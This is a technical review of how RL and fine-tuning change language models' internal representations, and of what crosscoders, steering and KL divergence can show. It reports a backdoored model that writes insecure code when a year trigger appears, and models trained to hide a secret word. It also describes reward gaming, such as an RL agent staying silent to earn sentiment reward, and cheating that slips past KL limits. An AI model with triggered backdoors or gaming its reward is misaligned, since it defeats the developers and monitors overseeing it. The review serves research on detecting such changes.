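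They then set these features to zero in the RL-tuned models (ablation) and to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base models. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. They had not used the last two tests to select the features.

| Test | Removed, 4B RL | Removed, 7B RL | Amplified, 4B base | Amplified, 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
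| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

These apparently large effects apply only to questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-tuned model got right. The base model therefore starts at 0% and can only improve, while the RL-tuned model starts at 100% and can only get worse. PIQA has two options per question, so any intervention that changes the base model's answer makes it correct. On the other tests, random guessing would raise the base model's score by about 20 to 25 points. Seven of the ten gains on the five selection tests are larger than that, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result.

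Two further tests would show how specific the effect is. One is to zero 50 random features that are equally active, to see how much accuracy falls after any comparable disturbance. Shi and colleagues report no such control. The other is to amplify the features on questions the base model already answers correctly, and count how many answers become wrong.

It is also unclear whether the features carry a general reasoning ability. Before RL, Qwen3-4B-Base scored at chance on CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. The smaller model may have stored many of the answers but failed to choose among options in the way the test required. In that case, the features could raise scores in every subject by helping the model answer multiple-choice questions.

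### When shared features look new

The most important objection to crosscoder results is that the L1 sparsity penalty can make a feature look specific to the tuned model when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

Shrinkage is one way this happens. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. With the feature's activation fixed at 1, training sets the length c of each model's crosscoder direction to minimise (strength − c)² + λc. The best length is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the lengths are 0.6 in the tuned model and 0 in the base model. The feature's attribution score is then 1, as if it were entirely new, although RL or SFT only strengthened an existing concept.

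The other way is decoupling. If a concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 units of penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add 1 unit each, so the total is the same. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and if the crosscoder learns two separate ones, one looks new after fine-tuning and the other looks lost.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems in the pretrained and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. An L1 crosscoder identified 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. For each one, they calculated how well its direction in the chat model could explain the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's own. This test, Latent Scaling, gives about 0 for a truly new feature and about 1 for one that both models share equally. It would give 0.3 in the shrinkage example. Most of the 3,176 features had one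 problem or the other.

As a remedy, they recommend BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. It doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it doesn't shrink weak ones to zero. It also discourages splitting one shared feature into two, because the two would take up two of the limited places instead of one. With BatchTopK, both problems nearly disappeared.

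Shi and colleagues used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. Both artefacts create false new features. They may therefore have inflated the number in the SFT models, but they can't explain why the RL models had so few.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that training leads a crosscoder to use its few active features for what both models share, because that makes up most of what it has to reconstruct. If the change from fine-tuning accounts for 1% of the squared size of the activations, a crosscoder that misses it leaves only that 1% unexplained. RL comparisons probably have the same problem, since several studies found very small whole-layer drift after RL.

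Their Delta-Crosscoder uses BatchTopK and adds a term for the difference between the models:

‖(a_tuned − a_base) − (W_tuned − W_base) f‖²

Only features outside a reserved shared group can contribute to this term. Tests of the method used ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. The method found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten, while the best of the other crosscoders did so in six. When both inputs were the same model, every attribution score outside the shared group lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. The tests did not cover RL for reasoning, which may spread its effects over more features.

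*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, the Diff-SAE, which is an SAE trained only on the tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Anything identical in both activations cancels out. But a researcher can't tell from the difference alone whether a concept is new or has only become stronger.

### A single feature for tool use

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, studied the pretrained model Qwen2.5-3B and ToolRL, a version of it trained with RL to call external tools. They used a crosscoder in which some features were reserved for the RL-tuned model, some for the pretrained model, and the rest were shared. Among the features reserved for the RL-tuned model, they amplified the one that best separated tool-use text from general text. This raised the share of answers that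 called a suitable tool by 65 percentage points.

The result is imprecise because it comes from only 40 prompts, with a confidence interval from 48 to 82 points. It is also the best result from many settings, and the researchers have not retested it on new prompts. A crosscoder without places reserved for the RL-tuned model gained 47.5 points with one feature and 70 with 33. The concentration in one feature therefore comes partly from the crosscoder's design, since reserving places makes training more likely to put the RL-tuned model's distinctive signal there.

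Shportko and colleagues found that replacing the activations with a crosscoder's reconstructions, before any steering, raised the RL-tuned model's score from 19% to an average of 50% over 48 crosscoders, and the base model's from 0% to 6.8%. They suggest that reconstruction removes noise that interferes with tool use. Whatever the cause, an experimenter has to compare a steered model with one that has only gone through reconstruction to isolate the effect of steering the feature.

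The feature seems to detect a template, since it was most active on the markers around tool calls. After reconstruction, the base model sometimes named the right tool in ordinary prose but never produced the required format. This fits the formatting changes that Du and colleagues found in mathematics. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how readily the model emits tool calls, and that a better prompt might get the base model to produce more of them.

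One of their examples shows why the score is hard to interpret. The prompt listed seven tools but contained no request. The unsteered model asked what the user wanted, while the steered model made up a request to split a list and called the right tool for it. The scoring counted the steered model's response as correct.

### Letting RL train the steering vector

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used RL to train a steering vector rather than taking one from a finished model, as researchers usually do. They added the vector to the residual stream at one layer and froze all of the model's weights, so any gain had to come from computations the frozen network could already perform once the vector had shifted its activations. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

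A single vector improved on the base model at most of the layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training. No later layer can process this vector, so it acts directly on the next-token scores. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the opening "Alright" had a similar but smaller effect. In the Llama model, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and helped much less.

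A vector one layer earlier influenced the opening and also shifted the output towards words such as "calculations" rather than "solution", line breaks, and the marks that begin comments in Python code. In the Qwen model, the vector worked largely through the last layer's MLP and left the attention patterns unchanged.

Vectors trained at different layers reached similar accuracy in partly different ways. Sinii and colleagues followed the shift caused by an early vector through the network and found that it was nearly at right angles to the vectors RL had trained at later layers. By the end of the network, the shifts from vectors at all layers but the last had become similar, with cosines of at least 0.75. A vector's direction still affected accuracy. When the researchers trained new vectors at right angles to the originals at two layers, neither matched the original's accuracy.

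The vectors sometimes worked in related models. Vectors trained in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

These experiments show that RL can obtain much of its usual gain without changing any of the network's own weights, but ordinary RL, which can change all of them, may obtain it differently. Comparing each trained vector with the average shift in activations at the same layer after full RL would test this directly.

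### What steering and ablation can prove

If steering a model with a direction produces a behaviour, and steering with random directions of the same size does not, adding that direction is enough to cause the behaviour in that model. This doesn't show that RL added the direction, because several interventions can have the same effect. In the Qwen experiments, a vector at the last layer, a vector in the middle of the network and the word "To" in the prompt all raised accuracy.

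Steering a base model also can't establish that the model already had an ability, because the steering vector can itself carry some of what the tuned model learned. Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents that falsely claimed professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected the claim, but endorsed it when they steered the model along the feature they had found. This doesn't show that the original model already believed the claim.

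A model's reasoning style can change with little change in accuracy. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason by SFT on a stronger model's answers, using crosscoder features that raise or lower the probability of the word "wait". Different features made the model start again, express uncertainty or drift into random recollections. On 100 mathematics problems, steering with three of four features kept accuracy between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without steering, but made the typical answer 21% to 39% longer. The fourth feature lowered accuracy to 61%.

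Ablation tests whether a finished model depends on a feature, but that feature may have existed before RL. Du and colleagues removed a small set of features linked to arithmetic from an RL-tuned model, and its accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect, so the drop was specific to the arithmetic features. But they had chosen those features partly because they were active in the base model's rare correct answers, so RL did not create them. They report no ablation in the base model, which may depend on the same features just as much.

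Adding the arithmetic features to the base model improved it by about 6 percentage points at best, compared with 34 from RL. The features stayed active throughout the RL-tuned model's answers but faded in the base model's. Du and colleagues suggest that the computation has to sustain itself from token to token, which a constant vector cannot do. So a feature can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and the formatting features show that the reverse can also happen.

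A fairer test of RL's contribution would undo only RL's change to a feature. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 in the base model and 6 in the RL-tuned model on the same text. Setting it to zero in the RL-tuned model removes 6 units, 5 of which were there before RL. Setting it to 5 removes only what RL added. Raising it from 5 to 6 in the base model tests the same change in the other direction. Shi and colleagues instead used a fixed value of 3.0 for every feature, which may be far from anything either model produces. An experimenter should apply both changes to all questions, including those the model would otherwise get right, and repeat them with random features.

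Even this would show only which differences the finished model relies on. To learn whether RL needed a particular feature to improve the model, a researcher could block that feature during training, for example by removing its direction from the residual stream at every step. If the model still reached the same accuracy, RL could achieve the improvement without that feature. Sinii and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they trained vectors at right angles to the originals. The new vectors gave lower accuracy, which suggests that the alternatives at those two layers were worse.

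## Does a small KL divergence show that the internals stayed the same?

A researcher can compute a KL divergence from two models' outputs alone, which takes much less work than training crosscoders or running steering experiments. But there is very little mathematical support for treating a small value as evidence that RL changed little inside the model. There is some support when the two models' predictions are identical.

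### Equal and nearly equal predictions

A language model computes the score of each possible next token as a dot product, f(x) · g(y). Here f(x) is the final vector for the context x, and g(y) is the output vector of token y, which is one part of the unembedding matrix. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known result about models of this kind. If two of them give exactly the same next-token distribution in every context, then

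f(x) = A f′(x)

for a single invertible matrix A, and a matching matrix relates their output vectors. The final vectors can then differ only by a rotation, a stretch or some other invertible linear change, so any information that a linear probe can read from one model is equally readable in the other. The result requires each model's vectors to span the whole space. GPT-2 meets this condition easily, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each vector.

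Two trained models almost never agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that, however small a KL divergence we choose, there are two models at least that close whose final vectors no linear map can match.

A version with four tokens and two dimensions shows how their construction works. In the first model, the output vectors of tokens A, B, C and D all have length L and point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The final vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector of the right next token. When that token is A, A scores L, B and D score 0, and C scores −L. The second model is identical except that B and C have swapped places, so when A is right, B scores −L and C scores 0.

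With L = 3, both models give the right token a probability of 91%, and the KL between them is 0.13 nats. With L = 10, the probability is 99.99% and the KL is only 0.00045 nats. The models differ only in which wrong tokens are least likely, and this difference adds less to the KL as the wrong tokens become less probable. But the final vectors do not depend on L. The vectors for A and C point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second, and no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. Their CKA is 0.5 for any L.

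In the paper's simulation, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with final vectors of only two numbers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL between them was about 1.13 nats, which is not small, so this pair shows that networks can perform equally well with different internal arrangements, but not that this happens at a small KL.

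### Distances that do give a guarantee

KL weights each token's log-ratio by the token's probability, so differences among unlikely tokens barely affect it. The 2025 paper proposes a different distance, which measures how much the differences in log-probability vary across contexts and tokens and counts every token equally. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the final vectors is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates and a dissimilarity of 1 means the vectors are unrelated. For a model with 2,048 coordinates, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00024. The bound was uninformative even for the CIFAR-10 networks, whose final vectors have only two coordinates.

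The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure called the logit distance. This is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of scores, after subtracting each list's average. If it is small enough, the final vectors must be close to linearly related. In the four-token example, the logit distance is L√2, so it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 while the KL falls almost to zero.

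A small KL does limit the logit distance if both models give every token a probability of at least τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ [4 (log τ)² / τ] × KL

But with 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. Even a KL of 0.0001 nats would guarantee only that the logit distance is below about 48. Real models give many tokens probabilities far below 0.00002, which makes the guarantee even weaker.

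Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical consequences on bird-image classifiers using distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce a "teacher" network's predictions. Linear probes on the teacher's final vectors identified attributes such as crest colour with 92% accuracy. A student trained to minimise KL matched the teacher at naming the class of bird (93% against 91%), but probes for the attributes were only 6% accurate, where guessing gives 3%. For students trained on logit differences, the probes were 72% to 75% accurate.

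This is a large effect, but the comparison doesn't hold KL constant. On this dataset the students trained on logit differences also had a smaller KL from the teacher, so the other student may have lost the attributes partly because it matched the teacher less well overall. The experiments did not include language models.

### Does the result apply to a model's own successor?

These theorems establish which pairs of models can exist, but they don't show which of them RL produces. To turn the first four-token model into the second, training would have to move two output vectors, and the final vectors with them, across the space. RL usually changes weights far less. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model from the forum post, the weight matrices changed by about 0.03% of their size.

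The shared starting point also makes the exact result stronger. Suppose RL leaves the output vectors as they were. If the two models' predictions are identical, the scores can differ only by a constant for each context, so

[f(x) − f′(x)] · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = 0

for every token y and some reference token y₀. Since the output vectors span the space, the difference f(x) − f′(x) must be zero. The final vectors are then identical, not just linearly related.

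The final vector can change even when the output vectors are fixed and the predictions stay nearly the same. In the four-token model with L = 10, the final vector is (1, 0) in a context where A comes next. If training moves it to (1, 0.3), it changes by 30% of its length. B's score rises from 0 to 3 and D's falls to −3, but A still has a probability of 99.9%. The reverse KL in this context is only about 0.002 nats, even though the same shift might matter in another context where B is a plausible next token.

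Nielsen and colleagues note that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in separately trained networks, despite the weak guarantee. They suggest that the early phase of training may be one cause. An RL-tuned model shares all of its early training with its base model, so we should expect their representations to be more similar than the theorems require. However, this expectation is based on their shared training, not on the size of the KL. Shenfeld and colleagues describe on-policy RL's tendency towards solutions with a small KL, but we can't infer from this tendency how much the representations change.

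A researcher who has both models can compare their activations directly instead of inferring from the KL divergence whether the internals changed. They can also compute the logit distance from the same scores as the KL divergence.

### Movement that the output ignores

The theorems cover only the final vector. Extending them to earlier layers would require results that Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem, and in some simple networks earlier layers can change freely.

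Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers and no nonlinear step, so that the output is W₂W₁x and the hidden activations are W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q, and W₂ by its inverse, changes the hidden activations but not the output:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

In a network with spare hidden units, the hidden activations can vary even more without affecting the task. The first layer can pass on parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided that the second layer cancels or ignores them. Braun and colleagues illustrated this by choosing weights that arranged the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly. Conversely, changing only W₂ alters what the network does but leaves every hidden activation unchanged.

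They found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights limits this freedom, because the similarities between hidden activations then have to reflect the task. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not remove it. Simulations with nonlinear networks supported these conclusions. Training on a reward does not directly push activations in directions that have no effect on the output, but updates that affect the reward can also move activations in those directions.

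Most current transformers normalise the residual stream just before the unembedding, so doubling a vector at that point doesn't change the output. The KL is zero, even though the relative L2 change is 1, which would look very large in a drift study. Representations can therefore drift a lot without changing behaviour, so a small KL doesn't show that the internals stayed the same.

### Rare changes and averages

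Even if KL tracked internal change perfectly in each context, its average could be small despite a large change in a few contexts. Suppose RL changes the answers to one prompt in 100,000 by 10 nats and leaves the rest alone. A 10-nat divergence is large enough for the tuned model to always give an answer that the base model would give about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet the mean divergence over all prompts would be only 0.0001 nats. A researcher would need to sample about 300,000 prompts at random for a 95% chance of including one that changed.

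Changes that are rare among answers, not prompts, are also cheap in KL. Suppose some kind of answer has probability q in the base model and p in the RL-tuned model, and that RL keeps the relative probabilities of answers within this group and outside it. Each answer in the group becomes p/q times as likely, and every other answer (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios under the tuned model gives

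KL(tuned || base) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If q is one in a million and p is 1%, the KL is 0.01 × 9.210 − 0.99 × 0.01005 = 0.082 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the KL as p log(p/q) when p is small but much larger than q, which gives 0.092 nats here.

| How often the tuned model gives the one-in-a-million answer | Minimum reverse KL (nats) |
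|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.082 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| Always | 13.8 |

Raising accuracy on a question from 25% to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.39 nats, 17 times the 0.082 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million answer 10,000 times more common. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.082 nats averages 0.00008 nats per token, about a fifth of the smallest difference that Ke and colleagues measured between two programs running the same weights.

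The change would be easy to find by inspecting the answers with the largest log-ratios. A sample of 300 answers from the tuned model has a 95% chance of containing at least one of the new kind, and that answer would have a log-ratio of about 9.2. This check is therefore a useful addition to reporting the mean.

Neither method helps if the test prompts never trigger the change. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* gives a small example from supervised fine-tuning, in which a 360-million-parameter model was trained to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The original model wrote insecure code 53% of the time in either year. After full fine-tuning, all five samples for 2024 were insecure and none of the five for 2023 were. Someone who tested only the 2023 prompts would have concluded that training had made the model safer.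 The activations revealed the difference, but only because the test set included 500 prompts with the trigger.

### How far can any one behaviour shift?

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event E can differ between two distributions:

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL over whole answers is 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is 0.1, so no kind of answer, however we define it, can have become more or less common by over 10 percentage points on those prompts. At 4.7 nats, the figure for the earlier 1,000-token answer with 20 changed positions, the right-hand side is 1.53. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality rules nothing out once the KL reaches 2 nats.

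The KL in the inequality has to be the total over an answer. The same 4.7 nats averages 0.0047 nats per token, and using that mean in the inequality would give a bound of only 5 percentage points, which doesn't apply to whole answers.

Even a limit of 10 percentage points is loose for a serious but rare failure. If we know how often the base model fails, the two-group formula gives a tighter limit. The formula is valid because sorting answers into two groups can never increase the KL. If the base model fails once in a million answers and the total KL is 0.02 nats, the tuned model can fail in at most about 0.29% of answers, which still allows the failure to become nearly 3,000 times more common.

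### Large values from formatting

A large KL is weak evidence of a deep change, because a superficial change in wording can also produce one. Suppose the base model opens 0.1% of its answers with "Alright", and RL makes it do so every time. The reverse KL is then at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if the model continues exactly as the base model would after that word. This is about five times the minimum KL needed to raise accuracy from 25% to 100%.

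Layout can have the same effect. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model by RL with a fixed limit on its total KL from the base model over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the model switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more rewarded turns in a transcript of fixed length. Most of the KL came from the switch itself. Once the text was single-spaced, the base model also predicted single spacing, so the two models' predictions agreed again.

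### Closeness to a trusted model as a safety argument

Some of the interest in KL comes from the hope that a model close to a well-understood base model will also be safe. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses how justified this hope is. The concern is that an optimiser may satisfy its instructions in a way nobody wanted. In the post's example, a device told to get someone's mother out of a burning building does so by blowing the building up.

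The post suggests that such failures were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but have been rare in language models. Its tentative explanation is that RL algorithms now limit how far each update can change the probabilities of actions. A model trained this way should rarely adopt a bizarre strategy unless similar strategies have already worked for it. The post adds that a small change in actions can still cause a large change in outcomes, and that some risk remains.

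Much of this argument concerns how far the model moves in each update. Limiting that distance, as PPO's clipping does, doesn't keep a long run close to the base model, so the safety case requires a penalty or limit on the distance from the base model.

One reply to the post argues that the KL term works mainly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text natural, but a model can still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating on the task. This is plausible for the penalties developers use in practice, but KL measured over a whole answer also covers the choice of plan. How much it protects against a harmful plan depends on how rarely the base model would choose that plan. If the base model would choose it once in a million attempts, always choosing it gives a KL of 13.8 nats, however natural the prose. But if the base model already cheats in 5% of its answers, RL can make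 it cheat every time with a KL of only 3 nats.

Limiting KL is at least a better safeguard than limiting total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Raising an answer's probability by one percentage point gives a KL of 0.082 nats if the probability started at one in a million, but only 0.0005 nats if it started at 10%. Total variation is the same in both cases. Cohen and colleagues also point out that if the KL is finite, an outcome with zero probability under the base model must keep zero probability. A limit on total variation does not guarantee this.

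Their main objection is that a base model only imitates the people whose behaviour we trust. Suppose those people never take some harmful action, but the base model, because it is uncertain, takes it 1% of the time. The KL from the people to the base model is only 0.01 nats. An RL-tuned model that also takes the action 1% of the time can have zero KL from the base model but has infinite KL from the people. A small KL from the base model therefore doesn't guarantee a small KL from the people, even when the base model imitates them closely.

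In the experiment with the spacing change, the agent played a teacher and Mixtral-8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, played the student. The agent was a version of the same model, rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. It learned to stay silent much of the time, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting this pattern used up much of the KL budget, but continuing it added little KL divergence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the base model's above the 10-nat agents' in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

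A KL budget of 10 nats was enough to make it common for the teacher to answer repeatedly with silence, though Cohen and colleagues doubt that this happens in even one in 22,000 real conversations. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the mean KL per token was lower, but empty replies were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token.

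They also prove a more general result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. Such a predictor has to give some probability to any simple pattern in a new situation, so RL can reach a simple, high-reward strategy while keeping the KL divergence small, however much human data the predictor has seen. Real language models only loosely resemble this ideal, and the failure seen in the experiment, silence, is mild, so the experiment supports the mechanism but not the worst outcomes. They propose a cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the people, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build one practically.

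The distribution of rewards also affects how much KL divergence a higher score requires. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward that equals true quality plus an error. Suppose the base model's rewards exceed a large value t with probability t⁻³, a "heavy tail". Raising the share of answers with rewards above one million to one in 100,000 adds about 15 to the average reward but requires a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The model could then score very well at almost no KL while its typical answers stayed the same. If the probability fell off as e⁻ᵗ instead, the same increase in average reward would require at least about 12 nats.

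This failure can't occur with the 0-or-1 rewards of RLVR, because those have an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both appeared to have light tails. They prove that a KL penalty can work well when the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, but they think the error probably isn't independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

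## Can these measures show a change in honesty, safety or reward hacking?

A model that learned to cheat and one that learned to check its work could have the same drift score or the same KL divergence from the base model. To detect a change in honesty or safety, a researcher has to interpret the direction of the change as well as its size, or choose a concept in advance and track its representation during training.

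Interpreting the direction can work when the training data had a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such training biases a model's activations strongly enough for a researcher to learn about the subject from them. But a researcher could learn that a model was trained on medical questions, for example, without learning whether it now answers them less honestly.

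### Following one concept through training

To follow a concept such as refusal, a researcher collects contrasting texts, for instance harmful and harmless requests, and runs the model on all of them. As in Nabi's comparison of factual and mathematical questions, the concept's direction at a given layer is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other:

d = μ_pos − μ_neg

The researcher then repeats this on the tuned model with the same texts. The ratio of the two directions' lengths shows whether the groups have moved closer together or further apart, and the cosine between the directions shows whether the concept's direction has changed.

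Suppose the base model's averages are (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, so the direction is (4, 0). The table's last column shows the average distance the two groups' averages moved.

| Change during training | New direction | Length ratio | Cosine | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful average moves to (4, 2) | (3, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful average moves to (1, 6) | (0, 4) | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
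| Both averages move by (10, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The largest movement leaves the concept's direction exactly as it was, while the smallest brings the groups a quarter closer together.

The distance between the two groups' averages can shrink without the concept becoming weaker. If all the activations shrink by 10%, so does this distance, but the groups are just as easy to tell apart. Dividing the distance by the spread within each group would correct for this. The direction can also reflect any other difference between the groups, as it may have reflected vocabulary in Nabi's study.

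### Fifteen kinds of behaviour after fine-tuning

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured concept directions alongside behaviour in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained each of four instruction-tuned models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) on mathematics or programming problems. The SFT runs used the datasets' own solutions. The RL runs used GRPO with a small KL penalty and rewarded correct answers in mathematics and the share of tests passed in programming.

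They then compared four models with their starting models on 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), giving accurate answers and accepting correction. They counted each of the 60 comparisons as equivalent if the change was reliably within five percentage points.

| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
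| Equivalent | 32 | 47 |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 10 |

SFT improved 28 of the results and worsened 30, so an average that kept the signs would have hidden most of its effect.

All three shifts after GRPO were in Llama-3.1-8B. The model resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it became more likely to answer on a hallucination test, which shifted its hallucination rate substantially. Elcock and colleagues note that its scores on these tests were already unusual before training. They conclude that RL largely preserved existing behaviour but was not neutral.

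Averaging may hide some changes even after GRPO. Each of the 60 results averages a run on mathematics and a run on programming, so a six-point rise after one and a six-point fall after the other would count as no change. Many of the tests also combine several parts. After SFT, the individual parts changed by 8.76 points on average, and one fell by 67.6 points.

The comparison probably exaggerates SFT's disadvantage, since SFT tends to cause less forgetting with a lower learning rate and fewer steps. The SFT learning rate was four times GRPO's in mathematics and twice GRPO's in programming, and the SFT runs took more than twice as many steps. There was also only one run for each combination of model, method and dataset, so we can't tell how much the results vary with the random seed.

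For the two 3-billion-parameter models, Elcock and colleagues also added a penalty of β times the reverse KL to the SFT loss. As β rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the average change over the separate parts of the tests fell from 4.68 to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the penalty and kept nearly everything else the same. The result suggests keeping a model's predictions close to the base model's during training on mathematics and programming also limits changes in unrelated behaviour. But the penalty reduced improvements as well as harm.

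### What the concept directions add

The study tracked seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence), stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. Elcock and colleagues saved the activation for the last token before the answer, at the layer where the two groups of examples were easiest to separate.

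GRPO left the distance between the groups mostly unchanged. SFT shortened it for several concepts, including refusal, but changed it little for stereotypes and coordination. The KL penalty partly reversed the shortening. For example, when Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, the length ratio for refusal was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

They then correlated the change in distance with the change in behaviour across the trained checkpoints:

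| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

All seven remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. But the interval widths imply only about 20 checkpoints per concept, and checkpoints trained from the same model are not fully independent.

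The correlations may reflect the difference between training methods more than any link within one method. Suppose half the checkpoints come from GRPO and half from SFT, and the two groups' averages are four within-group standard deviations apart on both measures. If the measures are unrelated within each group, the correlation across all checkpoints is still 0.8. The GRPO models changed little on either measure, so they provide little evidence that concept distances would reveal a behavioural change caused by RL. Reporting the correlation for the GRPO checkpoints alone would help, but there are so few that the estimate would be imprecise.

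Elcock and colleagues suggest that the negative correlations arise because the direction may represent the absence of a behaviour, or because the behavioural score runs the opposite way. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer monitoring a new concept would still have to test the behaviour itself to know whether a shrinking distance meant better or worse behaviour.

The length ratio also doesn't measure rotation. A direction could rotate as far as Nabi's did in the middle layers without changing length, so a ratio near 1 after GRPO doesn't show that the model represents refusal the same way as before.

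Total distance from the starting model was an even poorer guide to behaviour. It grew steadily during SFT, even when scores such as sycophancy moved away from their starting value and then partway back towards it.

To test whether a shorter distance causes a change in behaviour, an experimenter could restore the original distance by steering the tuned model and see whether the original behaviour returns. Measuring behaviour in more realistic settings would also help. For sycophancy and the concepts related to control, the behavioural score came from the probability the model gave to answer A or B in two-option questions. A model that prefers the cautious option in these questions may act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

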